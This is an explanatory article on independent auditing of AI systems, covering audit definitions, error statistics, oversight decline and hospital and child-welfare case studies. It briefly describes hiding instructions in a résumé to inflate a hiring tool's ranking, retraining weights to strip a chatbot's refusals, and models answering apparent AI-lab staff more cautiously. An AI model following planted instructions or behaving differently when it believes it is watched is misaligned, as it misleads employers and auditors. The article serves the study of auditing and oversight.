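# Independent auditing of AI systems for correctness, bias and trustworthiness

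## What is an AI audit, and how does it differ from a test or a certificate?

An AI audit systematically checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Regulators, law firms, journalists, campaign groups, academics and consultancies all do work called AI auditing. They have examined software that ranks job applicants, risk scores that courts use for defendants, face recognition, chatbots and, more recently, the companies that train the most capable models. The practice comes partly from financial and safety auditing and partly from experiments in which social scientists tested employers and landlords for racial discrimination. These traditions share little besides the word "audit", which helps explain why there is no settled understanding of an "algorithmic audit", a problem noted in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

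### The parts of an audit

A hypothetical hiring tool, sold by a vendor to a large employer, reads each résumé and recommends some applicants for interview. The object of an audit is the thing being examined, in this case the version of the tool that the employer runs. The auditor judges the object against criteria, which are claims, rules or thresholds, such as the vendor's claim that the tool overlooks no more than 15% of qualified applicants. To do this, the auditor gathers and weighs evidence, such as the tool's recommendations for a sample of past applicants, the design documents and interviews with recruiters. The auditor then reports a conclusion that the claim holds, that it fails, or that the evidence cannot settle the matter.

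An audit report needs more than a verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, recommends that the report also include the scope, the reasoning and the conditions under which the conclusion stays valid. Those conditions matter because software can change after an audit. If the vendor replaces the model inside the hiring tool a week later, the conclusion is about a version that is no longer in use.

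Authors disagree about which of these parts are essential. The book *Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026) defines an audit broadly, as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). This definition doesn't restrict who does the evaluating, so the vendor's own engineers could audit the hiring tool.

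In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific, named target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. By independence they mean separation from the team that engineered the system, so a vendor's compliance department could qualify if it were separate enough from the product team. The aim of accountability excludes much academic work. For example, a fairness paper that experiments with a model its authors trained for the purpose has no real target, and nobody has to answer for the result.

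Sources disagree more sharply about access. *Auditing AI* co-author Danaé Metaxa, in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), describes AI audits as probing a system from the outside, typically without the company's consent. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the term for work in which the auditor has formal access to the system. A researcher who sends the hiring tool fictitious résumés is therefore doing a typical audit by Metaxa's description, but the framework wouldn't count it as an audit. It seems better to define the term broadly and describe each audit by how independent its auditor was and how much it covered, the two axes Bogen uses to sort audits in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*.

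### From paired applicants to algorithms

Metaxa's sense of the word is the older one in this field. According to a lecture by Head and Metaxa in *AI Auditing*, activists in the 1940s visited housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development turned the idea into a research method called the audit study. It usually compares two applicants who match in everything relevant but differ in one characteristic, such as race. In the postal version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés with randomly assigned names. Because nothing else differs systematically, a lasting gap in replies must come from the name. The best-known example, published by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, covered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely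 to get a callback.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying this method to internet platforms. As a historical warning, they cited SABRE, the reservation system in which American Airlines ranked its own flights above better ones from its rivals. The airline's president defended the practice before Congress, and in 1984 regulators ordered that anyone who asked could see the ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues argued that trying out a platform once or twice would miss most such problems, because many algorithms personalise their results and a harmful pattern appears only across many users. They also noted that the earlier housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually examines one platform, whose owner may have strong reasons to contest the result.

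### Tests, assessments and certificates

Several related activities are often mistaken for audits, and an audit may include some of them. One is evaluation, which measures what a system does. For example, the vendor might run 5,000 old résumés through the hiring tool and publish the share it classified correctly. An evaluation doesn't require an outsider, a threshold or a verdict. Even specialists use the terms loosely. *Book: Auditing AI* (Matias, 2026), which introduces the MIT Press book Matias co-wrote, uses "AI evaluation" and "AI auditing" almost as synonyms. The distinction is still useful because a result of "88% correct" doesn't tell a reader whether 88% is good enough or who checked.

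Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. For example, a red team might hide instructions to a hiring tool in a résumé's white space and see whether the applicant's ranking rises. If it does, the team has shown that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens with ordinary applicants. Partly for such reasons, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red-teaming as one component of testing and evaluation, to be used alongside the others.

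In an impact assessment, an organisation considers whom a system could harm and how, often before using it. The employer might write one before buying the tool. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* distinguishes these assessments from audits because they are mostly internal, while an effective external audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. The German Marshall Fund points out that a legal provision on "audits" may refer to either a self-assessment of this kind or a rigorous independent review.

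A certificate is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product or organisation meets a standard. An audit often supplies the evidence, and the certificate covers only what the standard covers. If a company that sells a hiring tool is certified for its management procedures, the certificate does not show whether the tool overlooks good applicants.

Assurance is the justified confidence that a check gives to people who rely on its result. An auditor who accepts the vendor's test data provides less assurance than one who draws a fresh sample. A bad audit can create unjustified confidence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for forensic DNA software, describes "audit washing", in which the claim of an audit lends credibility to a system that does not work.

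Some authors instead use "assurance" for an activity. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows this usage from accounting. It describes audits as looking at outcomes, mostly after deployment, and as punitive, while assurance also covers the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. Plenty of people who call their work auditing do all of that as well. For example, the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover company processes and continue throughout development and deployment.

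### Who audits, and what they audit

The standard classification sorts auditors by their relation to the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices they examine. In a first-party audit, the organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, the checking is done by a contractor or customer with a stake in the result, such as a consultancy hired by the vendor or an employer that has bought the system. In a third-party audit, it is done by an outsider with no stake, such as a university group or a newspaper. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) distinguishes third parties by their lack of any contractual relationship with the developer.

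The labels can be misleading in practice because sources define them differently. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool pays an outside consultancy to examine it. Under the contract test, this is a second-party audit. Birhane and colleagues would call the consultancy an internal auditor because they count anyone with a contract as internal. Kim and colleagues would call it a third party because they use the term for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Knowing who chose and paid the auditor is therefore more informative than knowing the label.

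Auditors face a trade-off between access and independence. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that first-party auditors have privileged access to internal documents and data but doubtful independence, while third parties may have only public data. Second parties fall in between on both counts.

An audit can examine the model, the application or the organisation's governance. Suppose the hiring tool's vendor built it on another company's general-purpose language model. An audit of the model might test whether it rates identical résumés differently when the name changes. An audit of the application would examine the vendor's instructions to the model, the cut-off score and how recruiters treat the recommendations. A governance audit would examine who approves the vendor's updates, where its data came from and what happens to complaints.

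Good results on one object do not carry over to another. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for the common mistake of judging the whole from a part. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a published audit of melanoma-detection systems that measured only the performance of the models inside them. It also cites a more careful audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, which covered only one product and listed what it left out.

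### How many AI audits are audits?

Davis and colleagues' August 2026 paper is a scoping review (a survey that maps what a body of literature contains) of work on system integration audits. These audits check how the parts of a system work together and with their surroundings. Aircraft makers have long had to undergo them, and Davis and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, to show what integration failures can do. They screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 in which integration was central.

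Only 26 of the 58 documents (44.8%) use the term "auditor". The other 32 describe an audit without naming an auditor, and often divide the work among developers, domain experts and users. Nearly two thirds of the 58 (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an approach instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues compared the documents with three conditions from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a systematic process that follows a standard or certification framework, and evidence at the same level as the risk, so that system-level faults get system-level tests. The documents met the third condition, which the selection criteria had nearly guaranteed. Most failed the first, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits".

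This evidence covers only part of the literature. The search, conducted in November 2024, used mainly academic databases, and the authors acknowledge that it may under-represent industry and grassroots work. Some proposals may not name an auditor because nobody has carried them out yet. Even so, a proposal for an audit ought to specify who would do it, and more than half of these do not.

### Errors, prevalence and samples

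Most audits of a tool like the one above consist mainly of counting its mistakes, and the counts are easy to misread. Suppose 100 people apply and 20 are qualified. An auditor compares the tool's recommendations with the ground truth, meaning the answers taken as correct.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Tool rejects | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

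The 8 unqualified people the tool recommends are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of all 80 unqualified applicants, or 10%. The 4 qualified people it rejects are false negatives, and the false negative rate is their share of all 20 qualified applicants, or 20%. The tool judges 88 of the 100 applicants correctly, only 8 more than a tool that rejected everyone would.

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of cases that truly have the property in question, here 20%. It affects how often a recommendation is correct. In the table, 16 of the 24 recommended applicants are qualified, about two thirds. If the same tool, with the same two error rates, screened a pool in which only 10 of 100 applicants were qualified, it would find 8 of the 10 and wrongly recommend 9 of the other 90. Fewer than half of its recommendations would be correct, although its overall accuracy would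 rise slightly to 89%. An error rate measured in one population is therefore little help in judging how far to trust a positive result in another, unless one also knows the prevalence there.

The auditor in this example saw only 20 qualified applicants, and another 20 might have given a different rate. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as the range of values for the unknown true rate that are compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level, commonly 95%. A 95% level means that if auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

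For 4 misses in 20, the interval runs from roughly 6% to 44%. The miss rate in the sample is 20%, above the 15% maximum the vendor claimed, but the auditor cannot say that the claim is false because 15% is within the interval. With 400 misses among 2,000 qualified applicants, the rate would still be 20%, but the interval would narrow to about 18% to 22% and the claim would fail. Precision depends on the number of qualified applicants in the sample, so an auditor who wants separate rates for men and women, or for smaller groups, needs far more data than the overall figure requires. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in sampling. If the vendor picked the résumés, or if the ground truth is only what past recruiters decided, a larger sample will narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

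## Why does demand for audits rise as people check fewer outputs?

One argument for AI audits is that they should become more valuable as human oversight declines. Human oversight means that people check a system's outputs or actions and have the power to correct or stop them. People check a shrinking share of AI outputs because AI systems produce more than the available people can review, and the reviews they still do catch fewer errors than they seem to. Those who rely on the outputs still need some reason to trust them. Auditing a sample of outputs, and the process behind them, provides part of that reason and takes far less work than reviewing everything.

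Suppose a company's AI system answers one million customer queries a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each answer. Checking every answer would take about 33,300 hours of work a day, so the company would need roughly 4,200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. Four reviewers could check a random sample of 1,000 answers in about a day.

### More output than reviewers

The most detailed recent figures are about software. Before its stock market flotation, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). If one engineer's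 daily code took 15 minutes to review in 2024, 45 times as much would take over 11 hours at the same pace. Either reviewing has become much faster or people read less of the code, and the prospectus doesn't show which. Montoro points out that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" or say how much of Claude's code reaches production without a person editing it.

The growth extends well beyond one company. GitHub, the platform that hosts much of the world's software, handled about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was handling 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same article describes human code review as the new constraint inside Anthropic. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, similarly reports that on a team of people and AI agents, the bottleneck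 moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. These accounts complicate the argument that people are checking fewer outputs, because code that has to wait for reviewers is still being reviewed.

Figures from Google and Anthropic also show plenty of human involvement. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, but human developers review it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*). In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026), which leaves most of it to people or to people and Claude together.

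However, an engineer can steer a change without checking it, by telling an agent what to build and accepting the code unread. The 88% figure therefore shows that people are still involved, but it doesn't measure how closely they check the work.

Anthropic has deliberately removed most of the user checks in Claude Code, its widely used programming agent. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default on several plans. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) reviews each action in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes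 changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### What do human reviewers catch?

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Attentive users would also approve most prompts, since most commands are harmless, but other data from the same product suggest more strongly that users approved them without reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when the question seems worth reading. About 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

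To test attention directly, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

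The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so the human check would have added almost nothing.

The testers had no project to protect, and a developer working with real files might check more carefully. Anthropic was also gathering support for a change to its product. It reports that the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like fatigue. But some of the fall may have occurred because people who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

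Long before AI agents, psychologists documented a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer, or to its silence, even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to all but a few events. They missed 41% of the events the aid didn't flag, while students who had only the gauges missed 3% of the same events.

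Expertise only partly protects people from following incorrect AI output. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of these ratings wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the supposed AI rating was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right for 20% of the images and the most experienced for 46%.

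Such results are a problem for laws that allow automated decisions only if a person reviews them. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, so the requirement makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to the employee who was supposed to catch them. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it, which means testing the human reviewers as well as the algorithm.

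But people can sometimes check less without getting worse results. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each examination for risk and helped radiologists read it, usually one for a low-risk examination and two for a high-risk one. Interim results showed that using AI cut the reading workload by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% in the standard arm, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

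The Swedish trial and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues both concern mammography, and their findings are compatible. After ten practice images, the experimenters gave wrong advice on 12 of the remaining 40 (30%). Deferring to advice that is wrong so often leads to many errors, whereas deferring to a system that is rarely wrong may lead to fewer errors than tired or hurried people make unaided. The Swedish trial also moved human attention to the examinations most likely to need it. The claim that remaining human checks are weak is therefore well supported, but it doesn't follow that removing some of them does harm. That depends on how accurate the system is where people use it, which somebody has to measure.

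### What can an audit replace?

People sometimes have good reason to trust AI outputs without an audit. A programmer often learns that generated code is wrong because the program crashes. A customer can go by past experience or the seller's reputation, and can perhaps sue if something goes wrong. These safeguards depend on errors coming to light, so they work badly for a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects. Neither the applicant nor the employer is likely to discover the mistake. Independent audits are most useful in cases like this, where a wrong answer looks the same as a right one.

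Checking a sample can replace a full review as a way to estimate the error rate, but it leaves nearly all the errors uncorrected. Suppose the 1,000 sampled answers in the earlier example contain 20 errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, so somewhere between 13,000 and 31,000 of the day's answers are probably wrong. The company can correct only the 20 it found, while attentive reviewers reading everything could have corrected them all. Sampling is also nearly useless for catching rare disasters. If one answer in the million is catastrophic, the sample has a one in a thousand chance of including it.

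Specialists also disagree about what sampling can show. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo doesn't trust test environments on their own and wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour outside them. Research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gives him some support. When its researchers varied the identity presented to a model but kept the tasks the same, models tended to answer supposed employees of AI labs more cautiously, although the effects were small on average. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, is nevertheless sceptical of having people evaluate random interactions, because it doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, since a sample of real use is good evidence about errors that have already happened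 but not about new kinds of failure.

Process audits can find faults that no reader of individual outputs would notice. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes work by the auditing organisation Eticas on a national child-welfare system in Latin America. The system's model uses data about 3.9 million children to produce monthly lists of those whom local offices should look at first. The developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds out of both training and testing, but the system still scored them, and a caseworker could not have detected the omission from one teenager's score.

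The same audit found that the model's headline statistic, 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranked children by risk, was misleading. At the threshold that triggered alerts, the model flagged 73% of the children the authorities later separated from their families. The other 27% triggered no alert, so a caseworker who reviewed every alert perfectly would still have missed them.

Differences between groups can be just as hard to see in a single case. Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of its positive predictions for men were correct, compared with 39.3% for women. A doctor who handles one alert at a time would have to track the outcomes of many alerts to notice that gap.

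An audit misses most individual errors, but it finds patterns that reading one case after another would not reveal. A hospital that can afford both audits and a full review of every output therefore has reason to keep both.

Auditing saves money when it measures a simple error rate, but the saving is less certain for a process audit. Thirty-three hours is enough to read 1,000 answers, but not to obtain the data, establish the ground truth or interview staff as well. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, which would make audits of the largest developers expensive, and Krywko reports a shortage of people qualified to do them. However, Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that small teams carried out all of their engagements on modest budgets, though they give no prices.

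### Who asks for audits?

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that audits would be useful. Economic demand also requires someone willing to pay for them. A company that saves money by cutting reviewers may prefer not to know how many errors it now misses. The people affected by these errors, such as patients and job applicants, can seldom commission an audit themselves.

Some demand comes from law, but compliance can be low. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York City's law on hiring software published the bias audit it requires. Customers can also insist on an audit before they buy, and procurement rules that required one would reward careful developers. However, Eticas assessed thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region whose developers had no such reward. Fixing the problems it found brought them no procurement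 advantage, certificate or better access to funding.

Insurers have a more direct interest, because those that cover losses from AI errors have to estimate how often the errors will occur. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, ties insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. Insurers could become an important source of demand for audits if buyers of AI systems start to require insurance, but they can also respond to an uncertain risk by excluding it from their policies.

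Incidents and lawsuits create demand for audits after the fact. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society organisations challenged a face recognition system that the law allowed only for finding fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations showed that officials had used it to run queries on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and in 2022 a court declared the system unconstitutional. The examinations were ordered to get facts that the operator would not otherwise have disclosed, not to make up for a shortage of human reviewers.

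Distrust between companies and the public creates demand for audits in much the same way. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that others could verify the slowdown. Krywko notes that there is no standard yet for a rigorous audit of this kind. This demand arises because outsiders can't check a company's promise to slow down, and it would exist even if the company's engineers read every line of code. Declining oversight is therefore one of several causes of demand, and it may not be the main one for developers of the most capable models.

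The best-known official estimate of the market's size comes from a 2024 UK government study, which counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance goods and services. Together they had over 12,500 employees and about £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of their inputs). These figures, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, reveal little about independent audits, because the category includes testing tools and advice, and only 84 of the firms (16%) specialised in AI assurance. In an earlier survey of people who identified themselves as algorithmic auditing practitioners, only 37% had ever taken part in an audit.

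Forecasts are even less reliable. The British government expects its domestic market to exceed £6.5 billion by 2035, which implies growth of about 18% a year. One private study predicts that the global market will grow from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, more than doubling every year. These forecasts are so far apart that they probably cover different activities.

### Fewer than twenty audits in a decade

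Published audits are rare even where governments use AI on vulnerable people with little other scrutiny, which suggests that need alone does not create demand. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for audits in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems over the past decade, and between ten and fifteen on the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

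They attribute this to funding. Auditors acquire skills when somebody pays for audits, they argue, so weak demand causes a lack of local expertise more than it results from it. Every Eticas engagement they describe took place because a development bank, an aid agency or a United Nations programme chose to pay for it, not because the law required it. They estimate that funders dedicate between $350 million and $600 million a year to AI in development, concentrated in about a dozen institutions, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance.

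The count is good evidence that need alone hasn't produced many published audits. It is weaker evidence that funding is what's missing, partly because it covers only published work. Eticas itself completed at least two audits in Latin America that the institutions behind them never released, and other auditors may have similar unpublished reports.

Some of the paper's own cases also point to obstacles other than money. Amnesty International, which is not short of money, could not finish auditing a system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was denied access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe state capacity as the "binding constraint" on AI systems in these regions, since a landslide warning is of little use if nobody can evacuate the village. They also have a stake in the answer, because Galdon Clavell heads an international association of algorithmic auditors and Eticas would be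 an obvious candidate for the work if funders began to require audits. Still, their proposal also addresses access, because a funder can make it a condition of a grant, which an outside campaign group cannot do.

### Comfort without information

More demand for audits is good only if the audits are informative. The accounting scholar Michael Power questioned whether audits were informative in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British public life. Auditors who could not inspect all of an organisation's work inspected its internal controls instead, and organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted to see. Power argued that auditing often became a ritual that gave people comfort but little knowledge of the work itself. When an audited organisation failed, people called for more auditing and seldom asked whether auditing worked.

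The objection applies with some force to AI, because the argument from declining oversight supports the shift that Power criticised, from checking the work towards checking the process that produces it. A company short of reviewers could write a review policy, and an auditor could confirm that the policy exists, without anyone learning more about the outputs.

An audit informs people if it could have turned out badly and if they would have heard about it. Auditors can meet the first condition by measuring errors against a threshold fixed beforehand, as well as inspecting documents. The child-welfare audit easily met this condition, since its findings contradicted the reassuring figure of 0.94. It failed the second because the institutions that commissioned it never published the report, which Eticas delivered in March 2020. The less alarming audit of Robot Laura was published in full. If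 clients can choose which reports to release, published audits will tend to be reassuring even when every auditor is honest.

For this reason, Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require publication in the contract, before there are any findings to suppress. They draw a parallel with medicine, where in 2005 leading journals began requiring trials to be registered in advance as a condition of publication. Among large, publicly funded cardiovascular trials, the share reporting a positive outcome fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards, though other changes in how researchers ran trials may explain part of that fall. An AI auditor's client has at least as much reason as a drug researcher to prefer favorable results, and far fewer audits than trials are registered before they begin.

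## How is an audit carried out, and what must the auditor be able to see?

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an influential template for companies that audit their own systems before release. The audit team first sets the scope by asking what the system is for and whom it might harm. It then identifies the people who build the system or are affected by it, collects documents, and tests the system. In the last stage, called reflection, the team weighs the risks it found and plans how to reduce them. The template borrows from aerospace, medicine and finance, and the paper illustrates it with an imaginary company that wants a smile detector for its photo booths.

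An outside auditor has to negotiate for the training data, which an employee can request from a colleague. The outside auditor also has to settle who may publish the results and whether anyone will check the fixes.

The audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital warning system, shows how these steps work in practice. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned it from Eticas and published the full report, *Robô Laura* (2021). By then Laura had processed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 clinics and hospitals. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, of Eticas, call the audit second-party in their text but third-party in a table.

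### Agreeing what to examine

The auditor and the auditee first agree on the scope and criteria, preferably in writing. If the scope is too narrow, the auditor can do everything else well and still miss the main harm.

In March 2021 Eticas drew up a plan of analysis and agreed it with the bank and the company behind Laura. The plan covered version 1.0 of the system, created in 2017, and only the part that predicts deterioration. Eticas would examine whether hospital staff could use and accept the system, how the company handled personal data, and whether predictions were worse for patients of a particular sex or age. To compare patient groups, the auditors checked whether each group's rates were between 0.8 and 1.25 times those of a reference group.

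This scope left out race and income. The IDB report describes Brazil's social inequalities at length and cites an American health algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were, but the records supplied for the audit included neither race nor income. The auditors acknowledge that they looked only for specific kinds of bias and say that the pandemic limited their fieldwork. Someone who heard only that Laura had undergone a bias audit could easily assume that the auditors had checked more.

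Next, the auditors map how the system works and whom it affects. Laura uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs over 24 hours, along with sex, age, room, ward and length of stay, to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Its general model was trained on about 121,000 admissions to six hospitals. A hospital with five years of its own data gets a separately retrained model, and each hospital's medical team chooses the score above which a patient counts as high-risk. Laura is therefore several systems, and results from one hospital may not hold at another.

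Mapping can go wrong if the auditors hear mainly from the people who built the system. The report cites two dated interviews, one with Laura's technical team and one with its managers and care coordinators. Much of the evidence that hospital staff accepted the system came from an earlier study and the company's own informal surveys. However, those surveys also found that doctors didn't usually interact with the display regularly.

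### Black box, white box and outside the box

The auditor then has to obtain access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access, each of which supports different conclusions. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, documents and staff.

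| Access | A conclusion it can support | A conclusion it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A hiring tool scores the same résumé lower under some names | No résumé exists that would make the tool fail |
| White-box | A little extra training removes a chatbot's refusals | Recruiters use the tool's scores as the vendor intended |
| Outside-the-box | The developers trained a model without data on 16-year-olds | The version now in use makes few errors |

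Black-box testing can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but an auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. White-box access makes it easier to find weaknesses that ordinary inputs rarely expose. Diakopoulos gives the example of guardrails, the training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. An auditor with the model's weights can retrain it slightly and check whether it stops refusing.

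The unpublished child-welfare audit benefited from both of the deeper kinds of access. The auditors found that the model gave large weights to some characteristics that were almost absent from its training data, such as substance abuse by the mother, which was recorded for 0.3% of children. Someone who could only submit cases to the model would have had to guess which rare characteristics to try. The auditors also learned that the developers had tested five possible targets for prediction and kept the one the model predicted best, separation from the family, although another target was closer to the harm the system was supposed to prevent. Testing the model could not have revealed the reason for that choice.

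The names of access levels don't have fixed meanings. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) counts training data and development documents as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for a limited view of a model's internals. A contract that promises "white-box access" should therefore list what the auditor will receive. It may also need more than one signatory, because a vendor that builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot give an auditor white-box access to that model.

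Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply from experience that the AI black box is "largely a myth", because auditors mostly need to know what happened to the people a system assessed, and can often find out without seeing the weights. Their argument is convincing for a system like Laura, where deaths and discharges are on record, but less so for a general-purpose model, whose worst failures may not have happened yet. Outcome data can also be as hard to obtain as weights. In the child-welfare case, Eticas had broad access to data because the institution that had funded the system prompted the audit.

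### What 2,874 hospital records could show

For the statistical part of the Laura audit, the company supplied 2,874 patient records from one hospital in southern Brazil, processed in 2020. Each record included the patient's sex, age and ward, Laura's score and prediction, and whether the patient died. The auditors also had the company's explanations and documents. For the bias tests, they analysed past outputs and did not submit their own cases.

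The report doesn't explain how the company chose these records. In them, 14.6% of patients died, although the report describes Laura's technique as a way to predict events that make up less than 5% of a dataset. The pandemic or the company's choice of records might explain the high death rate.

The auditors dropped seven patients under 18 because they were too few to analyse. Of the remaining 2,867 patients, 421 died. Laura had flagged 398 of them and missed 23, a false negative rate of about 5%. It had also flagged 420 patients who survived, so slightly fewer than half of its warnings preceded a death. The auditors took this to be a deliberate choice to accept false alarms to miss fewer deaths.

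But some of the 420 may not have been false alarms. If a warning brings a nurse in time to save the patient, the patient goes home and the record shows a wrong prediction. To tell such cases from false alarms, the auditors would have needed to know what staff did after each warning, or to compare similar wards with and without Laura. An earlier study, which the report summarises, compared 60 patients with infections or sepsis from before and after one hospital introduced Laura. The average time to attend to patients fell from 305 to 280 minutes, but the time until they received antibiotics did not change significantly.

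The auditors concluded that Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39 and recommended warning hospital staff about it. This conclusion rests on one missed death out of 12 in this group (8.3%), compared with one out of 20 among men of the same age (5.0%). The women's rate was outside the target range, at 1.43 times that of the reference group, men aged 60 and over. The 95% confidence interval for one miss in 12 runs from about 0.2% to 38%, so these records cannot show whether Laura misses deaths among young women more often than among other patients.

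The auditors also found that a smaller share of Laura's warnings were correct for young women than for young men, and treated this as a sign that Laura underestimates women's risk. But a lower share of correct warnings means a higher share of false alarms, which suggests that Laura overestimates it. Much of the gap arises because fewer of the young women died (5.5%, compared with 14.0% of the young men). Among patients who survived, Laura wrongly flagged similar shares of young women (17 of 205, or 8.3%) and young men (9 of 123, or 7.3%).

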